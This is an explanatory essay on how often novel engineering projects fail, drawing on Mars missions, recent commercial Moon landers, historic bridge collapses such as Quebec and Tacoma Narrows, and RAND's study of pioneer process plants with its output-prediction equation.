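Mars Observer's main engines burned hydrazine fuel with nitrogen tetroxide, an oxidiser that ignites the fuel on contact. For the long burn into Mars orbit, gas had to push both liquids out of their tanks at full pressure. Earth satellites use this kind of system mainly soon after launch. The Viking orbiters had pressurised their tanks during the trip to Mars and had trouble with it, so seven months before launch the Mars Observer team decided to wait until just before arrival to pressurise theirs. The pressure already in the tanks was enough for small course corrections on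 the way.

On 22 August 1993, 68 hours before the burn, the spacecraft opened the valves with small explosive charges. Controllers had switched off its transmitter because they feared the shock would damage the radio if it was on. They expected to hear from the spacecraft 14 minutes later but never did. The most likely explanation is that a little oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month cruise and collected in the plumbing. When the system came up to pressure, fuel would have met the oxidiser and burst the pipes, and the escaping propellant would have set the craft tumbling.

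Nobody can confirm this explanation, because the transmitter was silent and sent no data. If it is right, the change meant to avoid Viking's trouble exposed ordinary satellite valves to conditions in which they had not been tested. Engineers could have checked for such a leak on the ground by leaving similar valves in contact with cold oxidiser for a year. But they would first have had to suspect the valves, which had a good record in Earth orbit.

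Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost on 23 September 1999, is a simpler case. The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also nudged it off course. Software at Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, calculated these nudges in pound-force seconds. The navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took the numbers to be in newton-seconds, as the specification required. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated every nudge by that factor.

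The firings were also far more frequent than planned, because the craft had a solar panel on only one side and sunlight kept turning it. Radio tracking didn't reveal the drift clearly, because it measures motion towards or away from Earth much better than sideways motion. The navigators had aimed to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars. In the last week their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and on the final day to 110, but the team made no further correction. The true altitude was about 57 kilometres, low enough for the atmosphere to destroy the craft.

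The Space Review calls this a borderline case of spacecraft failure, because nothing was wrong with the spacecraft. Novelty also played little part. The team could have found the mistake before launch by comparing one file with its specification, and had further chances during the flight, when the tracking results looked odd.

NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to work on Mars for 90 days, and it lasted more than six years. By November 1982 its batteries were weakening, so controllers sent new software to change how the batteries charged. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. Controllers lost contact and tried for months to restore it, without success.

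A similar mistake ended the Soviet probe Phobos 1 in 1988, about two months after launch. Controllers sent a command sequence with a single wrong character, which switched off the system that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. This shutdown function was meant only for ground tests, but the onboard software had no safeguard against using it in flight. The batteries ran down before anybody noticed. In both cases a working machine failed because of a command that nobody had first tested on a faithful copy. The error doesn't change Viking's record as a first attempt, because the lander had done its job long before.

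### Landings on Mars that worked first time

The two Viking landings of 1976 were NASA's first attempts to land on Mars, and both succeeded. The earlier Soviet landers show how much a mission's plan can matter. Mars 2 and Mars 3 arrived in 1971 during one of the largest dust storms on record. Each had to release its lander about four and a half hours before arrival, so neither could wait for better weather. NASA's Mariner 9, an orbiter that had arrived about two weeks before Mars 2, waited in orbit until the dust settled.

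Each Viking lander stayed attached to its orbiter until the team was ready to land it. The first landing was due on 4 July, but pictures from orbit showed that the chosen site was too rough, so the team spent two weeks finding a better one.

NASA tested as many parts of the descent as it could. In 1972 engineers lifted full-size parachutes by balloon, then used rockets to accelerate them to supersonic speed in air about as thin as that of Mars. They also fired landing engines over simulated soil and changed the nozzles to disturb the ground less. They couldn't run the whole descent in one test because nowhere on Earth has both the thin air and the weak gravity of Mars.

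Viking's planners could not see boulders from orbit. Viking 1 landed about eight metres from a rock about two metres wide, and hitting it would probably have wrecked the lander. Good preparation had removed many possible causes of failure, but a safe landing still required some luck.

Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, looked riskier to many people. The rover weighed about 900 kilograms, several times as much as Spirit or Opportunity, which had bounced to a stop inside airbags. Airbags strong enough for Curiosity would have been too heavy. If the rover had landed on top of a platform with legs, it would have had to drive down from a height, and the platform might have been standing on a slope.

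NASA's answer was the sky crane. After the heat shield and parachute had slowed the craft, a rocket-powered frame carried the rover down. About 20 metres up, the frame began to lower the rover on three nylon cords while both kept descending. When the wheels touched the ground, the engines had less weight to support, so their thrust dropped. The computer detected touchdown from this drop, cut the cords, and sent the frame off to crash at a safe distance.

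Much of this was less new than it looked. The heat shield's shape and the type of parachute came from Viking. Engineers opened the full-size parachute in a large wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet, and tried out the cords indoors with a test rover. For the full sequence they relied on simulation, running it thousands of times with different winds, air densities and small errors. The simulations used measurements from earlier landings, which the Viking team hadn't had.

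The care took time and money. Curiosity missed its 2009 launch date, largely because its motors weren't ready. It launched two years late and cost about $2.5 billion, so the project was a shortfall before launch, although the mission then succeeded. Perseverance landed the same way in 2021. Two successes show that the idea works, but they are too few to show whether its chance of failure is 1% or 20%.

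### Moon landers since 2013

No spacecraft landed softly on the Moon between the Soviet Luna 24 in 1976 and China's Chang'e 3 in 2013. Since then nine teams have sent landers, and most had never built one before.

| Team | First attempt | Outcome | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chang'e 3, December 2013 | Landed and worked | Chang'e 4, January 2019: landed and worked |
| SpaceIL (Israel) | Beresheet, April 2019 | Crashed | None |
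| India | Chandrayaan-2, September 2019 | Crashed | Chandrayaan-3, August 2023: landed and worked |
| ispace (Japan) | Hakuto-R Mission 1, April 2023 | Crashed | Resilience, June 2025: crashed |
| Russia | Luna 25, August 2023 | Crashed before its landing attempt | None |
| Astrobotic (US) | Peregrine, January 2024 | Lost propellant, never attempted a landing | Griffin-1: not yet launched |
| JAXA (Japan's agency) | SLIM, January 2024 | Landed on its nose, worked in part | None |
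| Intuitive Machines (US) | IM-1, February 2024 | Toppled, worked in part | IM-2, March 2025: toppled, worked for less than a day |
| Firefly (US) | Blue Ghost 1, March 2025 | Landed and worked | Blue Ghost 2: not yet launched |

The entries for Russia and JAXA need caveats. Russia inherited the Soviet landing record, but Luna 25 flew 47 years after its predecessor, so it was close to a first attempt by a new team. JAXA also flew a shoebox-sized lander called OMOTENASHI in 2022 and lost contact with it before it could try to land. Counting it would make JAXA's first attempt a failure.

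No one attempted a Moon landing between 1 January and 5 December 2026. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that NASA had talked of up to four commercial landers launching in 2026, but that none had launched by late October. An explosion on the launch pad grounded the rocket for Blue Origin's lander, and Firefly and Intuitive Machines delayed their landers to 2027. China called off Chang'e 7's launch in August, hours before liftoff, and has postponed it to 2027 at the earliest.

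Griffin-1 was the only lander still due in 2026. In mid-November, Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) still listed it for the end of the year, though a NASA slide had already listed January 2027 as the earliest date. Russia isn't planning a quick second landing attempt, since its next Moon mission is an orbiter (David, *Can Russia make a lunar comeback in 2028?*, 2026).

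#### Scoring a lander on its side

Five of the nine first attempts failed if SLIM and IM-1 count as successes, and seven failed if they don't. SLIM has the better claim to success because its main purpose was to show that a craft could land within 100 metres of a chosen point, and it came down about 55 metres away even though one of its two main engines had lost its nozzle. It came to rest with its solar panels facing the wrong way, but it started working again when the Sun moved round to light them.

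IM-1 is more disputed. It broke a leg on touchdown and came to rest tilted, but sent back data for about a week. NASA and Intuitive Machines called the mission a success. Mehta (2025), in *Everything you need to know about NASA CLPS Moon landing missions*, describes a hard landing and accuses them of having "skewed the success criteria" to call it a success. Foust counts only Blue Ghost 1 as fully successful among the first four missions of CLPS, NASA's commercial lander programme. Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, calls Blue Ghost 1 the first "completely successful" commercial landing, so IM-1 could still count as a partial success.

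Whether such a landing counts as a failure depends on whose goals are used to judge it. A company that wanted to prove it could reach the surface and communicate with Earth largely did so. NASA had paid for the delivery of working instruments and got some use from them, but trouble retrieving data and the hard landing kept it from validating an advanced landing sensor on board. A customer with a rover to unload would have lost its whole mission. IM-2 carried a drill and a rover and could use neither as intended, so it is fair to call it a failure.

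#### Why some teams did better

Chang'e 3 was China's first lander but its third Moon mission. The orbiter Chang'e 2 had already photographed the landing area in detail. The lander paused about 100 metres above the ground, scanned it for rocks and slopes, and moved to a clear patch before descending. Engineers had rehearsed this on Earth with a test lander hung from a tower by cables, which took part of its weight to imitate the Moon's weaker gravity. They couldn't rehearse the long braking phase from orbit, which needs a vacuum and a speed of more than 1.5 kilometres per second. Chang'e 3 landed successfully, and China's next three landers also worked. However, the Chang'e 3 rover, Yutu, lost the ability to drive within about six weeks.

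The commercial teams had much less to spend. NASA's contracts for the first American landers ranged from $77 million to $93 million. Jatan.space's *We’re building future technologies for the Moon without closing missed milestones* reports that about half of recent landing attempts failed and argues that small budgets mean fewer backup systems and less testing. Fuel reserves are also small, because every extra kilogram of fuel displaces payload worth at least several hundred thousand dollars. A lander with little fuel left can't hover while it corrects a problem.

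NASA at first planned to buy many cheap attempts and accepted that some would fail, an approach it called "shots on goal". But when it planned to fly an expensive rover, VIPER, on Astrobotic's Griffin lander, it delayed the flight by a year and paid the company another $67.8 million for extra tests. It later took VIPER off the flight, so Griffin-1 will test the lander without the rover.

Several of the commercial failures involved measuring the lander's height. When the first ispace craft flew over a crater rim, its measured height jumped by about three kilometres, and it rejected the correct reading as a sensor fault. It then hovered far above the surface until its fuel ran out. ispace had changed the landing site late in development, and its simulations hadn't covered that terrain properly. On ispace's second attempt, the laser that measured height gave usable readings too late for the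 craft to slow down. IM-1 couldn't use its lasers because technicians had left a safety switch on before launch. IM-2 also had trouble with its height readings.

A better checklist would have been enough to prevent the switch fault. The crater rim caused trouble because nobody noticed that a new landing site had made an old assumption unsafe, which a simulation with the right terrain would have shown. It is harder to say whether testing could have caught the late laser readings, since a test on Earth can't easily combine the speed, distance and surface of a real approach. ispace published detailed findings within weeks of its second crash, which should help other teams. Most companies share far less, according to Jatan.space, so new teams risk repeating others' mistakes.

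### Small counts of unlike missions

Five of the nine first attempts failed, a rate of 56%. The beta-distribution method in the FAA's draft guidance gives a plausible range of about 25% to 83%. If the two tipped landers also count as failures, the range becomes roughly 46% to 95%. These ranges overlap too much to show whether first attempts fail about half the time or much more often.

Splitting the list into state agencies and private teams makes the samples even smaller. Two of the four state agencies failed outright on their first attempt, as did three of the five private teams. That is no evidence of a difference, though there are good reasons to expect one. The second attempts hint at a gap, since China and India succeeded while ispace and Intuitive Machines had trouble again, but that is only four missions.

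The Soviet Union and Russia failed outright in 15 of 19 Mars launches and NASA in 5 of 22, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain. Their rockets, electronics, money and testing all differed, so we can't tell from the count how much each contributed to the gap. The three Soviet failures of 1973 all trace back at least partly to one batch of bad transistors, so treating them as independent trials makes the record look more informative than it is.

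The landing sites also differed in difficulty. Blue Ghost 1 aimed for a lava plain, while Intuitive Machines sent both of its landers towards the south pole, where the ground is rough and the low Sun casts long shadows that make camera images harder to interpret. Firefly's success may be due to a better lander or an easier landing site.

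## Bridges that went beyond earlier designs

Bridge engineers usually move beyond tested designs gradually, by taking a type of bridge that works and making the next one longer, lighter or thinner. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued that this habit can lead to collapse. They studied 143 structural accidents and picked out five episodes in which a well-established type of bridge suddenly failed.

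| Year | Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways and twisted |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Iron truss | Wind pressure |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | Compression members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | Wind set the deck moving |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled |

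Sean Brady, an engineer who investigates structural failures, summarises their explanation. In the early bridges of each type, some effect was too small to matter. The effect grew as the bridges got larger, until it determined whether they stood. The designers followed the accepted method of their day, but the profession had forgotten the conditions under which that method worked.

The Dee Bridge fits this account well. Its spans of almost 30 metres were the longest of their type, at a time when founders rarely cast a beam longer than about 9 metres. Builders joined several beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a reserve of strength, but the ties squeezed and bent the beams. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian who made Sibly and Walker's work widely known, writes in American Scientist (2004) that the government's inspector disliked this kind of girder but virtually admitted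 passing the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be working. The bridge fell the following year, just after a load of gravel was added to its roadbed.

The two box girder bridges that fell during construction in 1970 also fit this pattern well. Welding locks stresses into steel plates and leaves them slightly warped, and thin plates with these flaws buckle under smaller loads than perfect ones.

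The Tay Bridge is a weaker example because much of the trouble was poor work on a fairly ordinary structure. It was the longest bridge in the world, but none of its individual spans exceeded what engineers had already built. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what may have hit the bridge on the night it fell. Researchers who later enlarged photographs of the wreck found signs that its joints were loose and had cracked from repeated loading. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained".

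### Quebec, 1907

The Quebec Bridge was meant to cross the St Lawrence River with the longest cantilever span in the world. In a cantilever bridge, an arm extends over the river from each main pier, and an anchor arm on the landward side balances it. A shorter span hangs between the tips of the two river arms. The weight over the river compresses the lower chords, the long members along the bottom of the arms, most strongly near the main piers.

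The original plan had a span of 488 metres. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, recommended 549 metres, which would save time and money on the piers and make the span slightly longer than the Forth Bridge's 521 metres. Longer spans are harder mainly because of their own weight. If a designer enlarges a structure by an eighth in every dimension, its weight rises by 42% (1.125³) but the cross-section of each member rises by only 27% (1.125²), so the stress caused by its own weight rises by an eighth. Real bridges don't scale so neatly, but much of the steel in a very long span is needed to support the weight of the rest.

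For this reason, designers have to assume a weight, work out the forces, choose members to carry them, add up their weight and start again if the total doesn't match what they assumed. Peter Szlapka, the designing engineer at the Phoenix Bridge Company, didn't do this. According to Griggs, in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, he designed the anchor arm using weights for the river arm and hanging span that he had estimated for the shorter bridge.

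The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) accepted that a first estimate of the weight would be wrong, but the commissioners blamed the engineers for never revising it. By early 1905, the engineers could have calculated the anchor arm's weight to within about 2% from the drawings, and little of the steelwork had been fabricated. Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, when the whole anchor arm had been fabricated and part of it was standing. He estimated the extra stress at 7% to 10%, judged this safe and let work continue.

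Cooper had already left little margin for such an error by allowing stresses of up to 24,000 pounds per square inch under the heaviest loading, when the usual limit was 16,000. The commissioners concluded that the weight error would have condemned the finished bridge even if the lower chords had been strong enough.

But the chords were also too weak. A member in compression can bow sideways and fail at a load far below what would crush the steel. For an ideal straight column that is free to pivot at its ends, that load is π²*EI*/*L*², where *L* is its length, *E* is the stiffness of the material and *I* measures how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending. Each lower chord at Quebec consisted of four tall ribs of riveted plates, joined by latticing, a zigzag of much lighter bars.

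The latticing had to make the four ribs bend as one. Two identical plates bonded face to face are four times as stiff as the same plates bending separately, and connecting ribs that are spaced apart increases their stiffness far more. If the latticing fails, *I* drops sharply, and so does the load the chord can carry.

C. C. Schneider, a bridge engineer who reviewed the design after the collapse, found the latticing too weak for many of the members it connected. An appendix to the inquiry (Government of Canada, 1908) notes that latticing was often the same size throughout a bridge, even where the members differed greatly. One Quebec chord, A9L, had a cross-section of 781 square inches of steel, and another had 301. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, a later engineering study, identifies A9L as the first chord to buckle, followed at once by its counterpart on the other side.

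Nobody at the time knew enough about large latticed columns to design them both safely and cheaply. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* recounts that the commissioners found almost nothing on the subject in textbooks or journals. Yet the designers had not run the special tests needed to confirm their judgement, although the company and the commissioners both ran tests of this kind after the collapse. The commissioners also thought that engineers could already build an unquestionably safe span of this length if they used considerably more steel. With better knowledge, engineers could have worked out how much of that steel they could safely leave out.

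The engineers also had a visible warning. In August 1907 Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector at the site, found that a rib of A9L was bent 19 millimetres out of line. A little over a week later, it was 57 millimetres out. Others insisted that the bend had been there from the start, so McLure went to New York to persuade Cooper in person. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed the Phoenix company to put no more load on the bridge, but the order did not stop work at the site. The bridge fell late that afternoon and killed 75 workers.

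Canada then appointed an international panel, whose members argued over rival designs and consulted widely. Griggs (2016), in *Quebec Bridge, part 2*, reports that by the time work began, everyone involved believed nothing could go wrong. In 1916, part of the lifting equipment broke while crews were raising the new centre span into place. The span fell into the river, and 13 people died. The bridge opened the next year and still has the world's longest cantilever span.

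### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a main span of 853 metres, then the third longest in the world. Its proportions were more unusual than its length. The span was 72 times the width of the deck and 350 times the depth of the girders. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, had a longer span, but its ratio of span to width was less than half as large, and its deck weighed more than five times as much per metre.

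Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first proposed stiffening the deck with trusses 7.6 metres deep, at a cost of $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a leading suspension bridge designer, replaced them with solid girders 2.4 metres deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. He justified the change with deflection theory, which accounts for how a suspension bridge's cables resist changing shape because of the weight they already carry.

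In simplified form, the theory is the equation *EI w*⁗ − *H w*″ = *p*, where *p* is an added load on each metre of deck, *w* is the resulting sag, *EI* is the deck's bending stiffness and *H* is the tension in the cables. If the sag forms a smooth curve of length *L*, the deck contributes π²*EI*/(*HL*²) times as much stiffness as the cables. Doubling the length cuts the deck's relative contribution to a quarter, so a deep truss seemed a waste of money on a long span.

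This reasoning was sound for traffic and other slow loads. Designers also treated wind as a steady sideways push. On that assumption the bridge could withstand a wind of 193 kilometres per hour, but it fell on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 68 kilometres per hour.

An article in STRUCTURE magazine explains the modern account of the collapse, torsional flutter. When the deck twists, it changes the airflow around it, and that changes the force of the wind on the deck. A simple equation for the twist angle θ shows what can happen:

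*J*θ″ + (*c* − *aU*)θ′ + *k*θ = 0

*J* is the deck's resistance to angular acceleration, *k* is its stiffness in twisting, and *c* is the damping, which removes energy from the motion. *U* is the wind speed, and *a* depends on the shape of the deck. For a blunt shape like Tacoma's, *a* can be positive. The bracket then becomes negative at wind speeds above *c*/*a*, and the twists grow because each one gains more energy from the wind than it loses. A steady wind is enough to cause this. Even a careful static analysis misses it, because the engineer assumes the deck is still, so θ′ is zero and the whole term vanishes.

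The timing was wrong for resonance, which many textbooks have blamed instead and in which the wind happens to push in time with the bridge. Air flowing past the girders would have shed whirls roughly once a second in that wind, but the deck twisted about once every four or five seconds. Engineers still disagree about why the deck, which had been moving up and down that morning, began to twist. A common explanation is that a band holding one of the cables at mid-span slipped.

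Engineers had seen many signs of trouble. Workers noticed large vertical waves in the deck during construction. Other recent suspension bridges had also moved in the wind, and the oscillations of the Thousand Islands Bridge were potentially destructive. Frederick Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, was testing models of the Tacoma bridge in a wind tunnel and had recommended curved shields to smooth the airflow. The state approved them only days before the collapse.

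Engineers had known about the danger of wind for much longer. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied failed suspension bridges in the 1840s and concluded that storms were the greatest threat to them. He relied on weight, stiffness and diagonal stays to control the motion. Petroski (2007) describes how later designers gave up these features one at a time. They dropped the stays early in the twentieth century. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 without a stiffening truss, but its deck was wide and heavy enough to stay steady. During the 1930s engineers applied the same slim look to remote bridges that were too narrow and light to make up for the lost stiffness.

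Four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, J. K. Finch of Columbia University published a history of earlier wind failures. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transport department, quotes him as writing that these difficulties "had simply been forgotten". Forgetting explains only part of the failure, because even Roebling, who knew that wind could destroy a flexible deck, had no theory to predict the wind speed at which it would happen. Theodore Theodorsen published such a theory for aircraft wings in 1934, but Robert Scanlan and others did not develop it properly for bridges until about 1971. In 1940 an aeronautical engineer might have seen the danger sooner than the best bridge designers did.

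The federal inquiry came to much the same view of existing knowledge as the Quebec commissioners had. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) wrote that they believed engineers could already design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that more research would make it cheaper. They also wrote that tests of stiffness under static forces do not necessarily apply to moving forces. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints their conclusions. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design think a bridge built to it would still be standing. Nobody can test that, but the 1950 replacement, with trusses 10 metres deep, has stood ever since.

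### The Millennium Bridge, 2000

London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension bridge for pedestrians, opened in June 2000. It swayed sideways under the opening crowds, and its owners closed it within three days. Nothing broke, but people had to hold on to the rails, so the bridge failed at its main purpose of carrying crowds safely.

A walker pushes sideways as well as down, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so the sideways push repeats at half the rate of the footsteps, or about once a second. Designers had checked footbridges against vertical forces but ignored the much smaller sideways ones, which had rarely mattered on shorter, stiffer bridges. The long, slender Millennium Bridge had natural sideways frequencies close to one cycle per second.

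After the closure, Arup, the firm that had engineered the bridge, had people walk on moving platforms and then sent groups of its staff across the bridge. It found that each walker's sideways force grew in proportion to the speed of the sway and reinforced the sway. The walkers were in effect cancelling the bridge's damping, much as the wind did at Tacoma. On the north span, the sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking, and then it grew quickly.

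For a crowd spread evenly along a span, Arup calculated the critical number of walkers as *N* = 8πζ*fM*/*k*, where ζ is the damping ratio, *f* is the frequency of the sway, *M* is the mass that effectively moves and *k* is the force from each walker per unit of sway speed. Doubling the damping doubles this number, so Arup fitted dozens of dampers. The bridge reopened in February 2002 and has not had the problem since.

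Researchers still disagree about how the sway starts. Petroski gave the usual explanation, that the bridge began to move for some reason and people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more. In 2005 Steven Strogatz and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a crowd suddenly falls into step this way. John Macdonald, an engineer at the University of Bristol, showed in 2009 that walkers who adjust where they put their feet to stay balanced can feed energy into a bridge without changing the timing of their steps. In 2021 Igor Belykh, Macdonald and colleagues argued that walking in step results from the swaying and need not cause it. The repair didn't depend on which explanation was right, because Arup had measured the force directly.

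This behaviour was new to the designers, but others had already seen it. Crowds had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, though footbridge engineers generally regarded these incidents as oddities. In 1993 Yozo Fujino and colleagues described the same effect on a crowded footbridge in Japan. In 1999 the Passerelle Solferino, a new footbridge in Paris, swayed on its opening day and closed at once. Its engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to expose such weaknesses.

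### The thirty-year cycle

Sibly and Walker noted that their five episodes were 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years apart. They suggested, as a point for discussion, that 30 years may be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with what the previous one knew. Petroski took the idea further; in his view, engineers grow complacent after long success, and a major failure occurs about once in each professional generation.

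The even gaps could be a result of how the five cases were chosen. If the first and last dates are fixed and the three between them fall at random, the chance that no gap is shorter than 28 years is (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. But that calculation assumes that nobody had any freedom in choosing the cases. If 20 failures between 1847 and 1970 could reasonably have qualified for the three middle places, there would be 1,140 possible sets of three, and about one of them would be this evenly spaced by chance.

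Sibly and Walker presumably chose their cases by the kind of failure and not by date, but they still had a lot of room for judgement. Their list includes the Tay Bridge, which did not have unusually long spans, and leaves out the Niagara-Clifton suspension bridge, which wind destroyed in 1889. If Niagara-Clifton replaced the Tay, the gaps between failures would be 42, 18, 33 and 30 years, with no apparent cycle.

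Forgetting between generations of engineers doesn't explain why trusses, suspension bridges and box girders should fail one after another on a shared timetable. Engineers retire every year, not all at once every 30 years, and each type of bridge has its own starting date. Forgetting could well explain why a particular type fails some decades after its early troubles, as at Tacoma.

In 1993 Petroski made a forecast, which is a better test than a pattern found afterwards. He predicted that the next major failure would come around 2000 and would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. Spans of this type were growing quickly, and their cables often shook in the wind. On the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, the cables swung by as much as 1.2 metres. Owners fitted dampers and ties, and by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed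 catastrophically.

Petroski then proposed that the two swaying footbridges had fulfilled the prediction. They closely match Sibly and Walker's mechanism, since an effect that designers had safely ignored became decisive. But they were not the type of bridge Petroski had named, and neither collapsed. After a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that it "might still be in the range". He later ruled it out because the cause was undersized connecting plates. The prediction is hard to prove wrong if either a swaying footbridge in 1999 or a collapse in 2007 could fulfil it.

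In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, Petroski gave about 2030 as the date of the next major bridge failure and named cable-stayed bridges as still a likely candidate. A cable-stayed bridge in Genoa collapsed in 2018, killing 43 people, but it had stood for 51 years and investigators blamed corrosion. The 2030 prediction would be a fair test only if someone specified in advance which types of bridge, years and kinds of failure count.

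### The bridges that stood

Like other case histories, these five show how bridges fail but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Inquiries recovered the drawings, letters and wreckage, and in two cases engineers could reproduce the failure mechanism in tests or models. Brady reports that each of the five types had shown warning signs before it failed. But the Golden Gate Bridge has moved in the wind and many cable-stayed bridges have shaken without collapsing, so it isn't clear how strongly such signs predict collapse.

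Larger collections of failures don't give a failure rate either. Joachim Scheer's *Failed Bridges* lists at least 440 failures but is incomplete, especially for floods, according to a review on happypontist, a bridge engineer's blog. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, scored 23 major accidents for signs of danger but included only one structure that was still standing. Neither Brady nor Petroski gives a rate for record-breaking spans or new types of bridge.

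Failures can be roughly counted for one narrow group, the bridges that set records for the world's longest span. Ten have held the record since 1883: Brooklyn, Forth, Quebec, Ambassador, George Washington, Golden Gate, Verrazzano-Narrows, Humber, Akashi Kaikyo and Çanakkale. Only Quebec collapsed, and it did so twice during construction. One failure in ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 38%, by the method in the FAA's draft guidance. As with rockets, the result depends on the starting date. Six bridges held the record between 1826 and 1883, and wind wrecked at least three of them.

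The count is also biased towards success, because a bridge that fell and was never rebuilt could not have held the record. It also misses Tacoma Narrows, since two longer spans were already standing when it opened. Its designers went beyond earlier practice in how slender and light they made it, which a list of the longest spans doesn't measure.

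## First-of-a-kind process plants and nuclear reactors

Case histories of bridges leave out most of the designs that stood. The evidence on process plants, which turn raw materials into products such as fuels, plastics and metals, is better because one study collected data on both new plants that ran well and new plants that didn't. RAND, an American research organisation, began the study in 1978 for the US Department of Energy. The department hoped to replace imported oil with fuel made from coal and shale, but the estimated cost of the plants needed to make it kept rising.

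RAND's team started with *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), a survey of estimating errors in weapons, public works and energy plants. The team published its main results in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). Merrow, Phillips and Myers report that cost estimates had risen sharply for all ten energy projects in the earlier work, and that three of the four plants actually built ran poorly.

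Ten projects were too few for statistics, so the team asked 34 companies about similar plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries. The companies supplied about 400 facts on each of 44 plants in the United States and Canada. The plants had cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars. RAND asked for plants with some new technology, accepted some standard plants as a baseline, and told companies not to pick a plant solely because it had gone wrong. The sample isn't random, because the companies made the final choice and RAND dropped another 14 plants that were missing important data.

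### How well the plants ran

Merrow and colleagues measured each plant's output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of the output its designers intended. They ignored the first six months because most new plants need some repairs and adjustments. Financial plans at the time usually assumed 85% to 95%.

Of the 43 plants with usable records, 22 (51%) fell short of 85% of their designed output. A true rate from about 37% to 66% would fit that result, by the method in the FAA's draft guidance. Output averaged 72%. Just over half the plants produced more than 75%, while ten produced 50% or less. Owners permanently lowered the rated capacity of many of those ten, and most reported losing money on them.

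The 51% is a rate of shortfalls rather than failures, so it shouldn't be compared with the 45% of new rockets that failed on their first flight. The ten worst plants come closer to failure, which would put the failure rate at 23% or less. However, the sample includes only completed plants, so it leaves out projects abandoned during construction.

### The equation for performance

To find out why some plants ran so much better than others, the team used multiple regression. This method looks for the weighted sum of a plant's characteristics that comes closest to the observed results. The best equation had four characteristics:

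*P* = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*S*

*P* is the predicted output as a percentage of the design output. *N* is the number of process steps that no commercial plant had used before. A step here is a unit that makes one chemical or physical change and may contain several large machines. Each new step lowers *P* by almost ten percentage points.

*B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and material balance equations that engineers knew from earlier commercial plants. Engineers use these equations to calculate how much energy and material enter and leave each step, and then to choose the size of the equipment. *W* is how much trouble the company's own engineers had with waste handling during development, which they rated from 0 to 5. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases.

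The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than the cost of those steps or their share of all steps. Merrow and colleagues think this is because the steps run in a continuous chain, so a cheap step that fails can stop the whole plant. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their designed output, and the rest averaged 66%.

They were more surprised by how strongly the balances predicted output. The number of new steps alone explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the balances raised this to 80%. Their best guess is that the balances reflect where in the chain the new steps are. If the last of ten steps is new, earlier plants can supply nearly all the figures, but if the first is new, engineers have to calculate what will flow into the other nine, and theory was often not good enough for that.

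Horvath (1983), in *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual*, explains how to collect this information for a proposed plant and put it into the equations. Suppose a company plans to make liquid fuel from coal. Three steps are new, earlier plants supply 40% of the balances, and engineers rate the waste problems at 3. Coal is a solid, so *S* is 1, and the prediction is:

85.77 − (9.69 × 3) + (0.33 × 40) − (4.12 × 3) − 17.91 = 39.6

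The company should expect about 40% of the designed output. The equation's typical error is 9.3 points, so two such errors either way give a range of about 21% to 58%. If the company replaced one new step with a proven one, the prediction would rise to 49%, and higher if the change also let it take more of the balances from earlier plants. Even then, a financial plan that assumed 85% would be far too optimistic.

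Together, the four characteristics explain 90% of the variation in output, but that figure probably overstates how well the equation would predict output at new plants. The team chose the four from at least 26 measures that it had compared with output in the same 43 plants, so some of the fit may be due to chance. Engineers also rated the waste problems after the plants had started running, and may have remembered more trouble at the plants that performed badly.

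The equation also gives implausible results at the extremes. It predicts 119% for a liquids plant with no new steps, no waste problems and fully known balances, and slightly below zero for a solids plant with five new steps, no known balances and the worst waste rating. Its prediction for the average solids plant, 48.5%, is very close to the 49% that these plants achieved, but this kind of regression forces the two averages to agree, so the match doesn't test the equation.

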